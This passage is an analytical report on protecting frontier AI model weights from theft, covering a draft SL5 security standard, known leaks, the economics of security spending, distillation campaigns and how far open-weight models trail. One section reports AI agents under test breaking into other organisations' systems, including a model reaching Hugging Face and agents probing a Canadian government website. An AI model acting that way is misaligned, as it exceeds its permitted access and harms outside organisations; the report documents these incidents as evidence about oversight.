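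She would also have to work in a room with no phones, wireless devices or video calls, and normally no windows. Only people with the highest of the five clearances could enter without an escort, and two of them would always have to be there. A colleague one level below would need a constant escort. The company's San Francisco office would need the same kind of rooms for its staff to reach the network from there.

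Staff would also accept limits on their private lives. At the middle level, they would report contacts with foreigners and face restrictions on second jobs. At the next level they would also report their travel, and at the highest level some restrictions would continue after they left the company. Anthropic and its competitors recruit from a small international pool of researchers, many of whom could easily work somewhere with fewer rules.

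Training could suffer even more. Under the draft, each enclave has to be in one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. A developer that trains one model across several data centres currently exchanges updates between them constantly, but it would have to move anything above the data limit on encrypted drives. The draft speculates that some kinds of training could work with one physical delivery a day, and it accepts that training across several sites may prove infeasible. A company could avoid the problem by building one enormous site, if it could find enough electricity in one place.

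To limit the disruption, the task force would let AI models write and run experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves, but still behind the air gap, without waiting for a full human review. Most of the burden would then fall on people who need access to the weights, including those who train models and those who study their inner workings. Some of the latter do safety research, which the protections against theft would slow down.

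### What only a government can supply

Vetting is the clearest example of a private firm's limits. A company can ask an employee to fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, check it against records it may lawfully buy, and interview people who know the employee, but it cannot search intelligence files. The draft describes its scheme as the best approximation a private company can manage, calls private vetting "inherently limited", and leaves open whether the scheme is good enough for SL5. Privacy law may restrict vetting further. According to the draft, it is unclear how much monitoring of staff is feasible in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based.

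A government could also provide better equipment. The draft requires two encryption devices from different makers on every link between sites, so that a flaw in one would not expose the data. The NSA certifies devices to a higher standard, but only government bodies and their contractors can get them. The same restriction applies to a federal programme for buying chips from trusted factories.

Under the draft, the company's own security chief or site manager decides whether a building is secure, and the task force asks whether this provides meaningful assurance. A manager who had promised the chief executive a finished building by June might well overlook a problem that a government inspector would not. Closing this gap does not require state custody, since an inspector could visit a private building.

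Deterrence is the protection a company is least able to provide for itself. *AI Security Priorities* reports how leaders and experts in AI, security and policy ranked possible improvements. They rated a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important, and sharing information about threats and incidents second. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to developers and discloses that it could profit from several of the recommendations. Irregular does not sell deterrence, so the top ranking is less suspect than some of the others.

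### Chips that do not exist yet

An AI chip works inside a host computer, and someone who controls the host can often interfere with the chip. The SL5 draft therefore calls for a chip that can protect itself. The chip would hold its own secret keys, encrypt everything it sends to other chips, refuse unsigned code and stop the host from reading its memory. It would also detect physical tampering, because data must be unencrypted while the chip processes them.

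Nvidia's Blackwell chips have some of these features, but they rely on the host's main processor to help isolate memory and verify code, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attacks. In 2024, researchers described a design called Ascend-CC that does not rely on the main processor, but it was not a product developers could buy.

Chip makers have to include such features before they send the final design to the factory. A developer that decided in 2027 that it needed them could not add them to chips it already owned, and would have to wait for a later generation. The task force lists as an open question whether suitable chips will arrive in time. *AI Security Priorities* also calls for a tamper-proof module for storing weights, but somebody would first have to design and build it.

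Even with the right chips, two technical problems would remain. Nobody knows how to reliably detect data poisoned by a skilled attacker, and the draft calls the best available defences inadequate. The draft also leaves open whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. A developer could avoid long-distance links, but it could hardly train a frontier model without outside data.

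The draft is incomplete, and nobody has tested it by building a frontier AI site to its standard and letting a team of state hackers attack it. It does not promise that its measures would stop the strongest operations, so a government that adopted them would have no guarantee of success either.

### Known thefts and leaks

The public record contains few cases and no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a state. The table leaves out distillation, which requires no break-in.

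| When | What someone obtained | Who | How it came to light | How certain it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google's confidential files on AI chips and the systems that run them | Linwei Ding, a Google engineer | Google learned that he had presented himself as the head of a Chinese start-up, and examined his activity | A jury convicted him in January 2026 |
| Early 2023 | Details of OpenAI's technology, from an internal staff forum | A hacker, whom OpenAI took to be a private individual | The New York Times reported it in July 2024 | The intrusion is well reported; the hacker's identity is not public |
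| March 2023 | Weights of Meta's LLaMA | Unknown, after Meta had given copies to approved researchers | The files appeared on a public forum | The leak is certain; the culprit is unknown |
| January 2024 | Weights of a model from Mistral | An employee of a customer with early access, according to Mistral | The files appeared online | Mistral confirmed it |
| April 2026 | Use of Claude Mythos, with no sign that the weights were taken | A small group, through an outside vendor | Press reports, which Anthropic investigated | Anthropic found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor |

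The two leaks of weights are weak evidence of how well a company can keep out hackers, because Meta and Mistral had given out the leaked copies themselves. The intruder at OpenAI read employees' discussions but reportedly did not reach the systems where the company builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach in 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. Outsiders might still not know about it if sources had not told the newspaper.

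The Google case is the most worrying for anyone who trusts private security. Ding began copying files in 2022, and Google did not find out until late 2023, although it has one of the most experienced security teams in the industry. The jury convicted him of economic espionage, which requires that a thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, but not that he work for an intelligence service. He took designs rather than weights, but an equally patient engineer with legitimate access to weights might have copied those.

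In most of these cases, the culprit or someone close to the incident revealed it. People posted files on the internet, talked to reporters or appeared in public as the head of a rival company. An intelligence service would try to avoid doing any of these things. It would want the developer to keep believing the weights were safe, partly so that it could steal the next model too.

Better evidence of what states can do comes from outside AI. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's cloud service and read the email of senior American officials. The State Department, a customer, noticed before Microsoft did. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. Few companies spend more on security than Microsoft, which also hosts other companies' AI models. In April 2026 senators asked Microsoft and eight other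 firms whether they could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models, according to the Office of Senator Banks.

The comparison with an email service probably makes weights look somewhat more exposed than they have to be. An email service must be open to hundreds of millions of users all day, but a developer can keep the weights on a few machines that almost nobody can reach. The comparison also shows that a state can defeat a rich company's security without unusual methods if the company has made common mistakes.

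### How much the silence proves

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of weights. Good defences would explain this, but so would thefts that nobody has noticed or disclosed.

The lack of public reports that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights is weak evidence that no state has done so. Suppose someone starts by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that such a theft has happened. If the public would learn of a theft eight times out of ten, hearing nothing should reduce that estimate to about 17 per cent. If the public would learn of it only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 47 per cent. The second assumption seems closer to the truth, given what RAND's experts said about how rarely such attacks become public.

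The starting estimate has to come from outside the calculation, and people who claim to know that thefts have happened have not published proof. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, made a claim about Chinese spies that remains unverified. He may have heard things at the company that outsiders have not, but a researcher would not necessarily see the evidence from a security investigation. *America's Superintelligence Project* and Rob Wiblin have voiced similar suspicions, which could be right but which outsiders cannot check.

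The lack of a visible copy is slightly more informative. OpenAI and Anthropic say Chinese developers have repeatedly distilled their models through customer accounts, which would perhaps be less necessary if China had been running stolen American models for years. But an intelligence service might keep a stolen model for its own use without telling any company.

### What the developers' own agents revealed

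In 2026 several developers disclosed that AI agents they were testing had got into other organisations' systems. These incidents were not thefts of weights, but they gave outsiders rare evidence of how quickly developers notice trouble inside their own operations.

OpenAI took roughly a week to learn that its model had broken into Hugging Face, according to a letter from ten members of the House of Representatives in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The agents had made little effort to be patient. A foreign intelligence service that wanted to stay hidden would take its time, so a company that needed a week to notice the agents may need far longer to notice the service.

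Other incidents took longer to emerge. In September, Transluce, an outside research laboratory, reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website in May and June, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Transluce could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, though they resembled earlier activity it had linked to the company. The timeline also mentions critics who blamed many of the year's incidents on the companies' own lax security rather than on rogue AI.

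The Next Web reported over the summer that three developers had used the same outside firm for security tests, and that the firm's test environments had stayed connected to the public internet while the models' safeguards were deliberately off. The firm, Irregular, told Reuters that someone had misconfigured the environment in the Anthropic and Meta cases, and that the models had not escaped from a sealed one. Irregular's staff helped write both *AI Security Priorities* and RAND's original study of weight security, so if that is right, some of the field's leading specialists made an ordinary mistake. It affected several developers at once because they shared a supplier.

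The incidents are weaker evidence about how well developers guard their weights. Companies do not store their most valuable files in test environments, and a firm that is careless with its test environments can still protect its weights strictly. At the time of The Next Web's report, the companies had disclosed every known incident themselves, and no regulator had caught any of them. That speaks well of the companies' candour, but it also means that the public knows only about incidents that a company noticed and chose to report.

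### What developers say about their present level

The leading developers rarely claim to be secure against states. Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic promises less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3 requires, and it has not committed to meeting SL4 on its own. OpenAI listed its measures for protecting Astra but did not say which attackers they would stop.

The SL5 Task Force, whose contributors include security staff from both companies, hopes to make SL5, the highest level, achievable in 2028 or 2029, which suggests that neither company has reached it yet. An undated forum post, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, puts most AI developers at SL2 to SL3 and estimates that SL5 could take five years of research and development. This is an outsider's estimate, not an audit, but it is consistent with what the companies have published.

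Ro Khanna's letters to five developers could have produced firmer answers, but the companies did not immediately comment on them. A company has good reason not to describe its defences or its worst breach in a public letter, because foreign spies can read it. But it could answer in a closed briefing and let Khanna say publicly whether he was satisfied. The public has only a developer's word for its security level until someone outside the companies tests their defences and reports the result.

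### How AI changes the contest

RAND collected its experts' estimates in 2024, before models could find unknown flaws in well-protected software. A developer now has such a model before anyone else and can use it to search its own systems first. Such searches apparently helped Anthropic fix thousands of internal security issues in 2026. A company that had repaired most of its software flaws would force a state to rely on slower and riskier methods, such as recruiting an employee or tampering with a chip delivery.

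A foreign intelligence service can also use AI to look for flaws, with either published models or its own country's, and it needs to find only one that the developer has missed. AI helps developers less against an insider, who doesn't need a flaw because the company has given him access. AI could shift the balance toward either side, so RAND's old estimates deserve less confidence than they did, though it is unclear whether they are too high or too low.

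The scale's highest level may also be the wrong test for a particular model. A state has a limited number of people who can run a billion-dollar operation, and it will not use them to steal a model it could match in six months. For most models, the more relevant threat is probably an ordinary state operation, which SL4 is meant to stop. A private company has a much better chance of stopping one, especially if it has already taken the SL3 measures, keeps the weights on few machines, and gets warnings from the government. It would still have to stop repeated attempts for as long as the weights were worth stealing.

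If a model could automate AI research, though, a rival state might well make stealing it a top priority. The model's developer would then need the kind of protection described in the SL5 draft, which would take the model off the internet and still depend on government vetting and future chips. The government therefore has a strong reason to start helping now, because neither a secure building nor a new chip can be ready in the month when a test first shows that a model is that capable. The case for the government taking the weights is weaker, since the company could keep them in a building approved by government inspectors, with staff the government had vetted.

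## Whether developers have reason enough to pay for that security

Even a company that could keep intruders out would still have to decide that the protection was worth the money and the delay.

A company that wants to maximise its profits spends on security until another dollar would reduce its own expected losses by less than a dollar. That dollar might save the rest of society ten, but the company has no financial reason to spend it. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it.

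Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland applied this kind of reasoning to computer security in 2002. Their model uses the amount a firm would lose in a breach, the likelihood of a breach if the firm does nothing more, and how quickly spending reduces that likelihood. Each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before, so the firm should stop spending well before the risk reaches zero. For the two families of curves they studied, the best amount to spend never exceeded about 37 per cent of the expected loss. The original model included only the firm's own loss, and Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues added losses to others in 2015.

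### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a thief has a 30 per cent chance of stealing a developer's weights if the developer spends nothing on guarding them. Spending s million dollars lowers the chance to 0.3 × e^(−s/100), so each additional $100 million removes about 63 per cent of the remaining risk. A theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion.

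The developer wants to minimise its spending plus its own expected loss, which is s + 2,000 × 0.3 × e^(−s/100). Each extra $1 million lowers the chance of theft by about 1 per cent of its current level. When the risk is 5 per cent, that reduction is 0.05 percentage points, which is worth $1 million to a firm with $2 billion at stake. The developer therefore stops at that level of risk, after spending 100 × ln 6, or about $179 million. If it counted the whole $22 billion loss, it would spend 100 × ln 66, or about $419 million, and reduce the risk to about 0.45 per cent.

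| Losses the developer counts | Spending | Remaining risk | Its own expected loss | Expected loss to others | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | $179 million | 5% | $100 million | $1,000 million | $1,279 million |
| Everyone's | $419 million | 0.45% | $9 million | $91 million | $519 million |

Spending the extra $240 million on security would reduce expected losses by $1 billion, but the developer itself would save only $91 million of that, so an executive who answered only to shareholders would reject the spending.

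The gap depends on how much harm a stolen model would do to others, which nobody knows. If that harm were $1 billion instead of $20 billion, the best spending would be about $220 million, and the developer's own choice of $179 million would be nearly right.

### Five developers with comparable models

Suppose five developers have similar models and each accepts a 5 per cent risk. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses its weights is about 23 per cent. If one developer spends the extra $240 million and cuts its own risk to 0.45 per cent, the combined risk falls only to about 19 per cent. If all five do so, it falls to about 2 per cent.

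It is optimistic to assume that each company's risk of theft is independent of the others', because a thief may move on to the least protected company. A careful developer also gains less from its own security if a rival's comparable model is stolen, because whoever has the stolen model can use it to compete with or attack the careful developer.

A serious incident at one developer could also damage the reputations of the others. Anthropic told prospective investors that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could harm the whole industry and bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also warned that other companies might not adopt similar safety measures, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported. Competitors and the public would therefore bear part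 of the harm from a careless developer's failure.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a developer suffers its loss whenever a theft happens. Much of that loss, including from angry customers, lawsuits and a lower share price, would come only if someone found out about the theft. In the invented example, a developer that expected to suffer the $2 billion loss in only one theft out of ten would spend nothing on security, because the first $1 million it spent would save it only $600,000. That example is too extreme, since a rival could use a stolen model to take customers without anyone discovering the theft. But a theft by a foreign intelligence service that kept the model for its own use might cost the developer very little.

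The formula also counts only what a company spends on security, though the resulting delays to research may cost it more. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If a six-week delay reduced revenue by 3 per cent for six weeks, the company would lose about $230 million, almost as much as the extra spending in the example. A delay that let a competitor take the lead could cost far more.

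The formula also assumes that more spending reliably reduces the risk of theft, but attackers adapt, and a spy who cannot get through the network may recruit an engineer instead. Private spending may be unable to remove some of the risk. If that part were 3 percentage points of the original 30, a developer that counted everyone's losses would still spend about $408 million, but its remaining risk would be about 3.5 per cent instead of 0.45 per cent. Better incentives would then achieve much less than the table suggests, and the government's help would matter more.

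### What developers have done so far

Few figures are public on what developers spend to protect their weights, but two former OpenAI employees have given unflattering accounts of its security. William Saunders told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers at the company could have bypassed its access controls and stolen its most advanced models. Leopold Aschenbrenner has said that he warned colleagues in an internal memo that OpenAI's security was badly inadequate against foreign theft. OpenAI disputed his description. Both men had left the company and were publicly criticising it when they gave these accounts, and they were describing a period when its models were much less dangerous. Still, restricting access costs little money. If Saunders was right, OpenAI had neglected to do it, perhaps because it would have inconvenienced researchers.

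Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is better evidence that developers have reason enough to pay for security. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. The effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers from training new models to safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

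No law required this transfer, which began months before Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. But the transfer was temporary and covered reliability and privacy as well as security, so at most 150 of these engineers worked on protecting weights. That is just under 3 per cent of the roughly 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September.

Anthropic said that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Under Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm that cared only about its own losses would respond the same way, because a more attractive target has a higher expected loss. Anthropic's response to the danger therefore does not show that it pays to prevent harm to people outside the company.

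Some of the work was also fairly basic. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that held weights or customer data. Yet in October 2024 it had described a plan to give nobody standing access to the weights. The two statements may not conflict, since those accounts may have had standing access only to systems that held customer data. But a company with a strong enough reason to protect its weights might have blocked outgoing traffic before it built a model like Mythos.

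Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, according to thezvi. The $419 million in the invented example would have been about 0.3 per cent of that, so lack of money was hardly the obstacle. Engineers' time is harder to replace, and security work takes them away from the next product.

### Competition and the price of delay

Anthropic publicly filed a prospectus on 26 October, before selling shares on the stock market. In it, the company acknowledged that it needs to release increasingly capable models to attract customers, and that stronger safeguards can delay those models and weaken its competitive position, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026).

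Anthropic's contracts make delay more expensive. It has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $269 billion for computing power, and must pay most of this even if it does not use the capacity. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage and can mostly cut back at will. If a competitor releases a better model while Anthropic is improving its security, its revenue can fall quickly while it still owes most of the money for computing. The company grew 45 per cent in the third quarter, which was slower than before, and Thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to models that compared poorly with its rivals'.

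In September, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom" that makes AI's risks more acute. He nevertheless announced Anthropic's six-week training delay in November. In its prospectus, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, takes the two delays to be the same.

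The blog also points out that no outsider saw the original schedule or can verify when training starts. It argues that Anthropic did change the schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay is therefore reasonably good evidence that the company will give up some time for security without being forced to. But one decision by one developer doesn't show that a competitor would do the same.

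### What customers, investors and insurers ask for

Amodei said in late 2025 that business customers want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Customers obviously also want to keep their own data private. They have less reason to ask how secure the weights are, because a bank can keep using a model as usual even if a spy copies it. Customers still improve weight security indirectly, since a developer that checks its staff and monitors its network to protect their data also makes the weights harder to steal.

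Better security against dishonest customers can reduce revenue. The Indian Express reported Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The company keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them. Some may be distilling its models, so catching them sooner would protect its technology but reduce its sales.

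Investors at least know about the danger of theft. Anthropic warned them that foreign states might attack it, that spies might get jobs there under false identities, and that outsiders might pressure employees to hand over data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The shares rose on the morning Amodei announced the training delay, by about 7 per cent according to Tech Trenches, or 8 per cent according to a Financial Times figure cited in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). The rise is very weak evidence that investors value security, because index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons and the prospectus had disclosed a delay five weeks earlier.

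Shareholders also have limited power over the company, because its seven founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes. The founders can therefore pay for security that impatient shareholders would reject, but they could also neglect security against shareholders' wishes.

An insurer could give a developer a more precise incentive by charging less for better security. It would have to be willing to cover the loss and able to check the developer's defences, which outsiders still cannot do reliably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. An insurer that excludes a theft and its consequences has no reason to charge less when a developer guards its weights well.

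Even a willing insurer may be too small to cover the full loss. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic AI incident, and that the entire industry might not be able to either. Suppose the developer in the invented example could buy only $500 million of cover. If the premium equalled the expected payout, cutting the risk from 5 per cent to 0.45 per cent would lower it from $25 million to about $2 million. That saving would repay less than a tenth of the extra $240 million.

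### Would liability close the gap?

If the developer had to pay for all the harm done with its stolen model, the externality would disappear. The developer would count the full $22 billion and choose to spend $419 million without a regulator telling it how much security to buy. It could also decide for itself which measures worked best.

In practice, victims would struggle to make a developer pay. They would have to show that the attacker used an AI model, that it was a copy of this developer's model, and that it made the harm possible. The developer could blame the thief, whose crime came between the developer's mistake and the injury. If victims could prove their case only a quarter of the time, the developer in the example would expect to pay $5 billion of the $20 billion after a theft. It would then spend about $304 million on security and leave a risk of 1.4 per cent, which is lower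 than 5 per cent but three times the best level.

Much would depend on the legal rule. Under negligence, victims would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and a court might excuse a company that took sensible precautions but was still breached by a foreign intelligence service. A published security standard would make these cases easier to decide. Strict liability would make the developer pay however careful it had been. That would give it more reason to look for better defences, but could be unfair to a company that had done everything it could to keep a state out.

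A company also cannot pay more than it has. Anthropic could afford a $20 billion judgment from its reserves, but a smaller developer might go bankrupt and leave most of the victims unpaid. Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance, but coverage would be subject to the limits of the insurance market. Liability would give developers even less reason to guard against secret theft by a rival government, because the main losses would be military or strategic and there might be nobody who could sue.

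### Reasons firms already have to invest

The invented example may understate how much a developer has to lose. CBS News reported that Anthropic's value was expected to exceed $1 trillion. A theft that reduced this by 1 per cent would cost shareholders $10 billion, five times the loss in the example. A developer facing that loss would spend about $340 million in its own interest, leaving a 1 per cent risk of theft. If the harm to others were still $20 billion, the best amount to spend would be about $450 million. The developer would then spend $110 million too little, compared with $240 million in the example.

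Fear of copying is a large part of this motive. Competitors most want a developer's methods and weights, and security work often protects both. Mathur reported that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into highly restricted environments to guard its algorithmic secrets. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, the company had set up an in-house security team and an executive risk council by early 2025, when it was valued at $61.5 billion.

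Reputation helps attract staff as well as customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "race to the top", though he concedes that the race to the bottom is "very real". This effect is probably weaker for weight security than for other kinds of safety, because a researcher may admire a company for publishing its test results but be less keen on one that bans phones and restricts travel.

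Government contracts could provide a stronger incentive. Brundage and colleagues recommend making outside audits a condition of public contracts, with especially strict rules for defence and health. But a developer could give the government a well-protected copy of its model while guarding the original less carefully. The condition would have to cover the whole company to prevent this.

Mitch and colleagues found that overseers in other American industries set up security rules because they believed market forces alone were not enough. This fits the reasoning behind the example, though it shows only what officials believed, not how much firms underspent.

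The commercial motives for security are also strongest for a developer with a lead to protect. A company several months behind earns less from its model and would lose less if it were stolen, but a thief could do nearly as much harm with it. In the invented example, a developer with only $500 million to lose would spend about $41 million on security and accept a 20 per cent risk of theft.

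## How much time guarding the weights buys

A developer could spend $400 million guarding a model's weights and find, six months after release, that anyone can download an equally good model. By then a competitor may also have copied many of the guarded model's abilities by training on its answers. If so, expensive security may buy too little time to be worth the money.

### The campaigns against American models

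In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it counted more than 16 million exchanges (a question and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic said it had traced some of the accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers.

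A larger campaign followed. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter dated 10 June in which Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. They used almost 25,000 accounts, so each averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might have. A developer therefore has to notice that thousands of accounts are acting together. Resellers make this harder by mixing a distiller's questions with those of ordinary customers and replacing each account the developer closes.

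On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the advisory, these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

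China rejected the accusation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that embassy spokesman Liu Chang said the agencies were deliberately attacking the country's progress in AI, and that the six companies did not reply to reporters' questions. The embassy had called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

The advisory is specific about models and methods, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory offers no direct evidence that the Chinese government directed the campaigns. Some of the advisory's dates also cannot be right. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant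 later versions of V3. The mistake doesn't undermine the general accusation, which fits what Anthropic reported seeing on its own systems, but it is a reason for caution about the details.

### What distillation can and cannot copy

A distiller chooses an ability, such as fixing software, and writes many thousands of questions that require it. Answers that show each step of the reasoning are especially useful because a model trained on them learns the method as well as the result. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and to grade answers against a marking scheme so that DeepSeek's own model could practise and learn from the marks.

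The distiller gets only the stronger model's answers, not its weights, its training data or the developer's methods. It still needs a good model of its own, engineers and a large supply of chips, and its model may remain weak at anything the questions did not cover. The new model also cannot easily learn to do things the stronger model refuses to do. Anthropic says the safeguards are unlikely to carry over, so the new model may agree to dangerous requests but be less able to fulfill them.

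Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits this description. The advisory says that Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, whose filters were meant to block dangerous hacking requests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google Chrome. K3 never gained full control of its target, while the best American models did in 20 of the 41 cases on average. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak performance.

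Nobody has published a good measurement of how much distillation helped the Chinese developers. NSA, CISA and FBI say it significantly shortened the development of their models and reduced its cost, but do not say by how much. The best evidence would come from training the same model with and without answers from American models, and only the accused companies could do that with their own models.

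The dates suggest that Fable's contribution to K3 was limited. Anthropic released Fable on 9 June and had to switch it off from 12 June to 1 July, and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Moonshot therefore had about 18 days to question Fable and train on the answers, which is enough time to refine a model but hardly enough to build one. But Moonshot had been distilling older American models since at least mid-2025, so the total contribution of American models to K3 could be much larger.

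### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from its earlier estimate of three months. Epoch combines each model's results on many tests into a single score and compares when open and closed models reached similar scores. The average gap was 8 points, and Tech Jacks Solutions gives the 90 per cent confidence interval as 7 to 11.

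An eight-point gap looks like more than four months of progress. Epoch compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier. But Kimi's score is so uncertain that its confidence interval includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

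Developers may also train their models to do well on public tests, which would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a gap of four months could really be nearly eight. The post also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may run the open models badly.

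Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these attacks as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

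AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests. The simulated networks also had no one defending them. AISI did not try to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

All these estimates are measured backwards from an open model to the closed model it matches. They do not predict when an open model will match today's best closed one, and AISI warned that its result might not hold for the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April. Early evidence suggests that it did hold. In September an American developer reported that the newest open model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete attack programs about as well as Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China cited this finding in a joint report in November, and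 concluded that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in hacking. The finding comes from one developer and covers only one part of an attack, but a five-month gap is within AISI's range.

### Counting the months lost

Suppose a thief steals a closed model's weights t months after its release, and an open model of equal ability appears L months after that release. The developer then loses L − t months of exclusive control. If the theft happens before release, t is negative and the loss is more than L months. The table uses AISI's range for L.

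| When the thief takes the weights | Loss if the lag is 4 months | Loss if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months before release | 7 months | 10 months |
| On the day of release | 4 months | 7 months |
| 1 month after release | 3 months | 6 months |
| 5 months after release | None | 2 months |

"Exclusive" here means that no hostile user has the model's abilities, since several American developers may have similar models. L also depends on the thief. Without the theft, a terrorist group would have to wait until somebody published an equivalent model. A Chinese intelligence service might get one sooner from a Chinese developer that had not yet published it, so a theft would gain it less time.

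A gain of three to six months is large relative to the American lead over China, which Dario Amodei puts at six to twelve months. The calculation also gives every month equal value. A month with a model that speeds up AI research could be worth more than a month with a better chatbot, because the thief could use the research model to build the next one sooner.

### The thief's chips

The months matter less to a thief who cannot run many copies. Suppose eight chips running a stolen model can together write 2,000 tokens a second, and an average exchange in the Alibaba campaign contained 2,000 tokens. Both figures are invented. A gang with eight chips would need about 11 months to generate as much text as that campaign collected, while a company with 800 chips would need just over three days.

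Eight chips might be enough to look for a way into one hospital's network, but they would be too few to run a national research programme or serve millions of customers. Limits on chip sales to China therefore reduce what a Chinese company or agency could do with stolen weights, but do little against a small gang. The limits also stop helping if the thief publishes the weights, because others can then run the model on their own chips.

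A thief with enough chips could also distil the stolen model better than any customer could, because nobody would close his accounts or alter the answers. He could also read the reasoning that developers often hide. Anthropic, which has long supported chip controls, makes a related argument for them: large-scale distillation needs advanced chips too. The Chinese companies' progress could also be a sign that the controls leak, even if Anthropic's argument is right.

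### What defenders can do with the time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the best closed models. A software company could use such a model to find and fix the flaws in its product and get its customers to install the new version before criminals have a comparable model. If that takes five months and the lag is seven, the customers are safe. If someone steals the model after one month, the customers are exposed for four months. If nobody notices the theft, the company has no reason to hurry.

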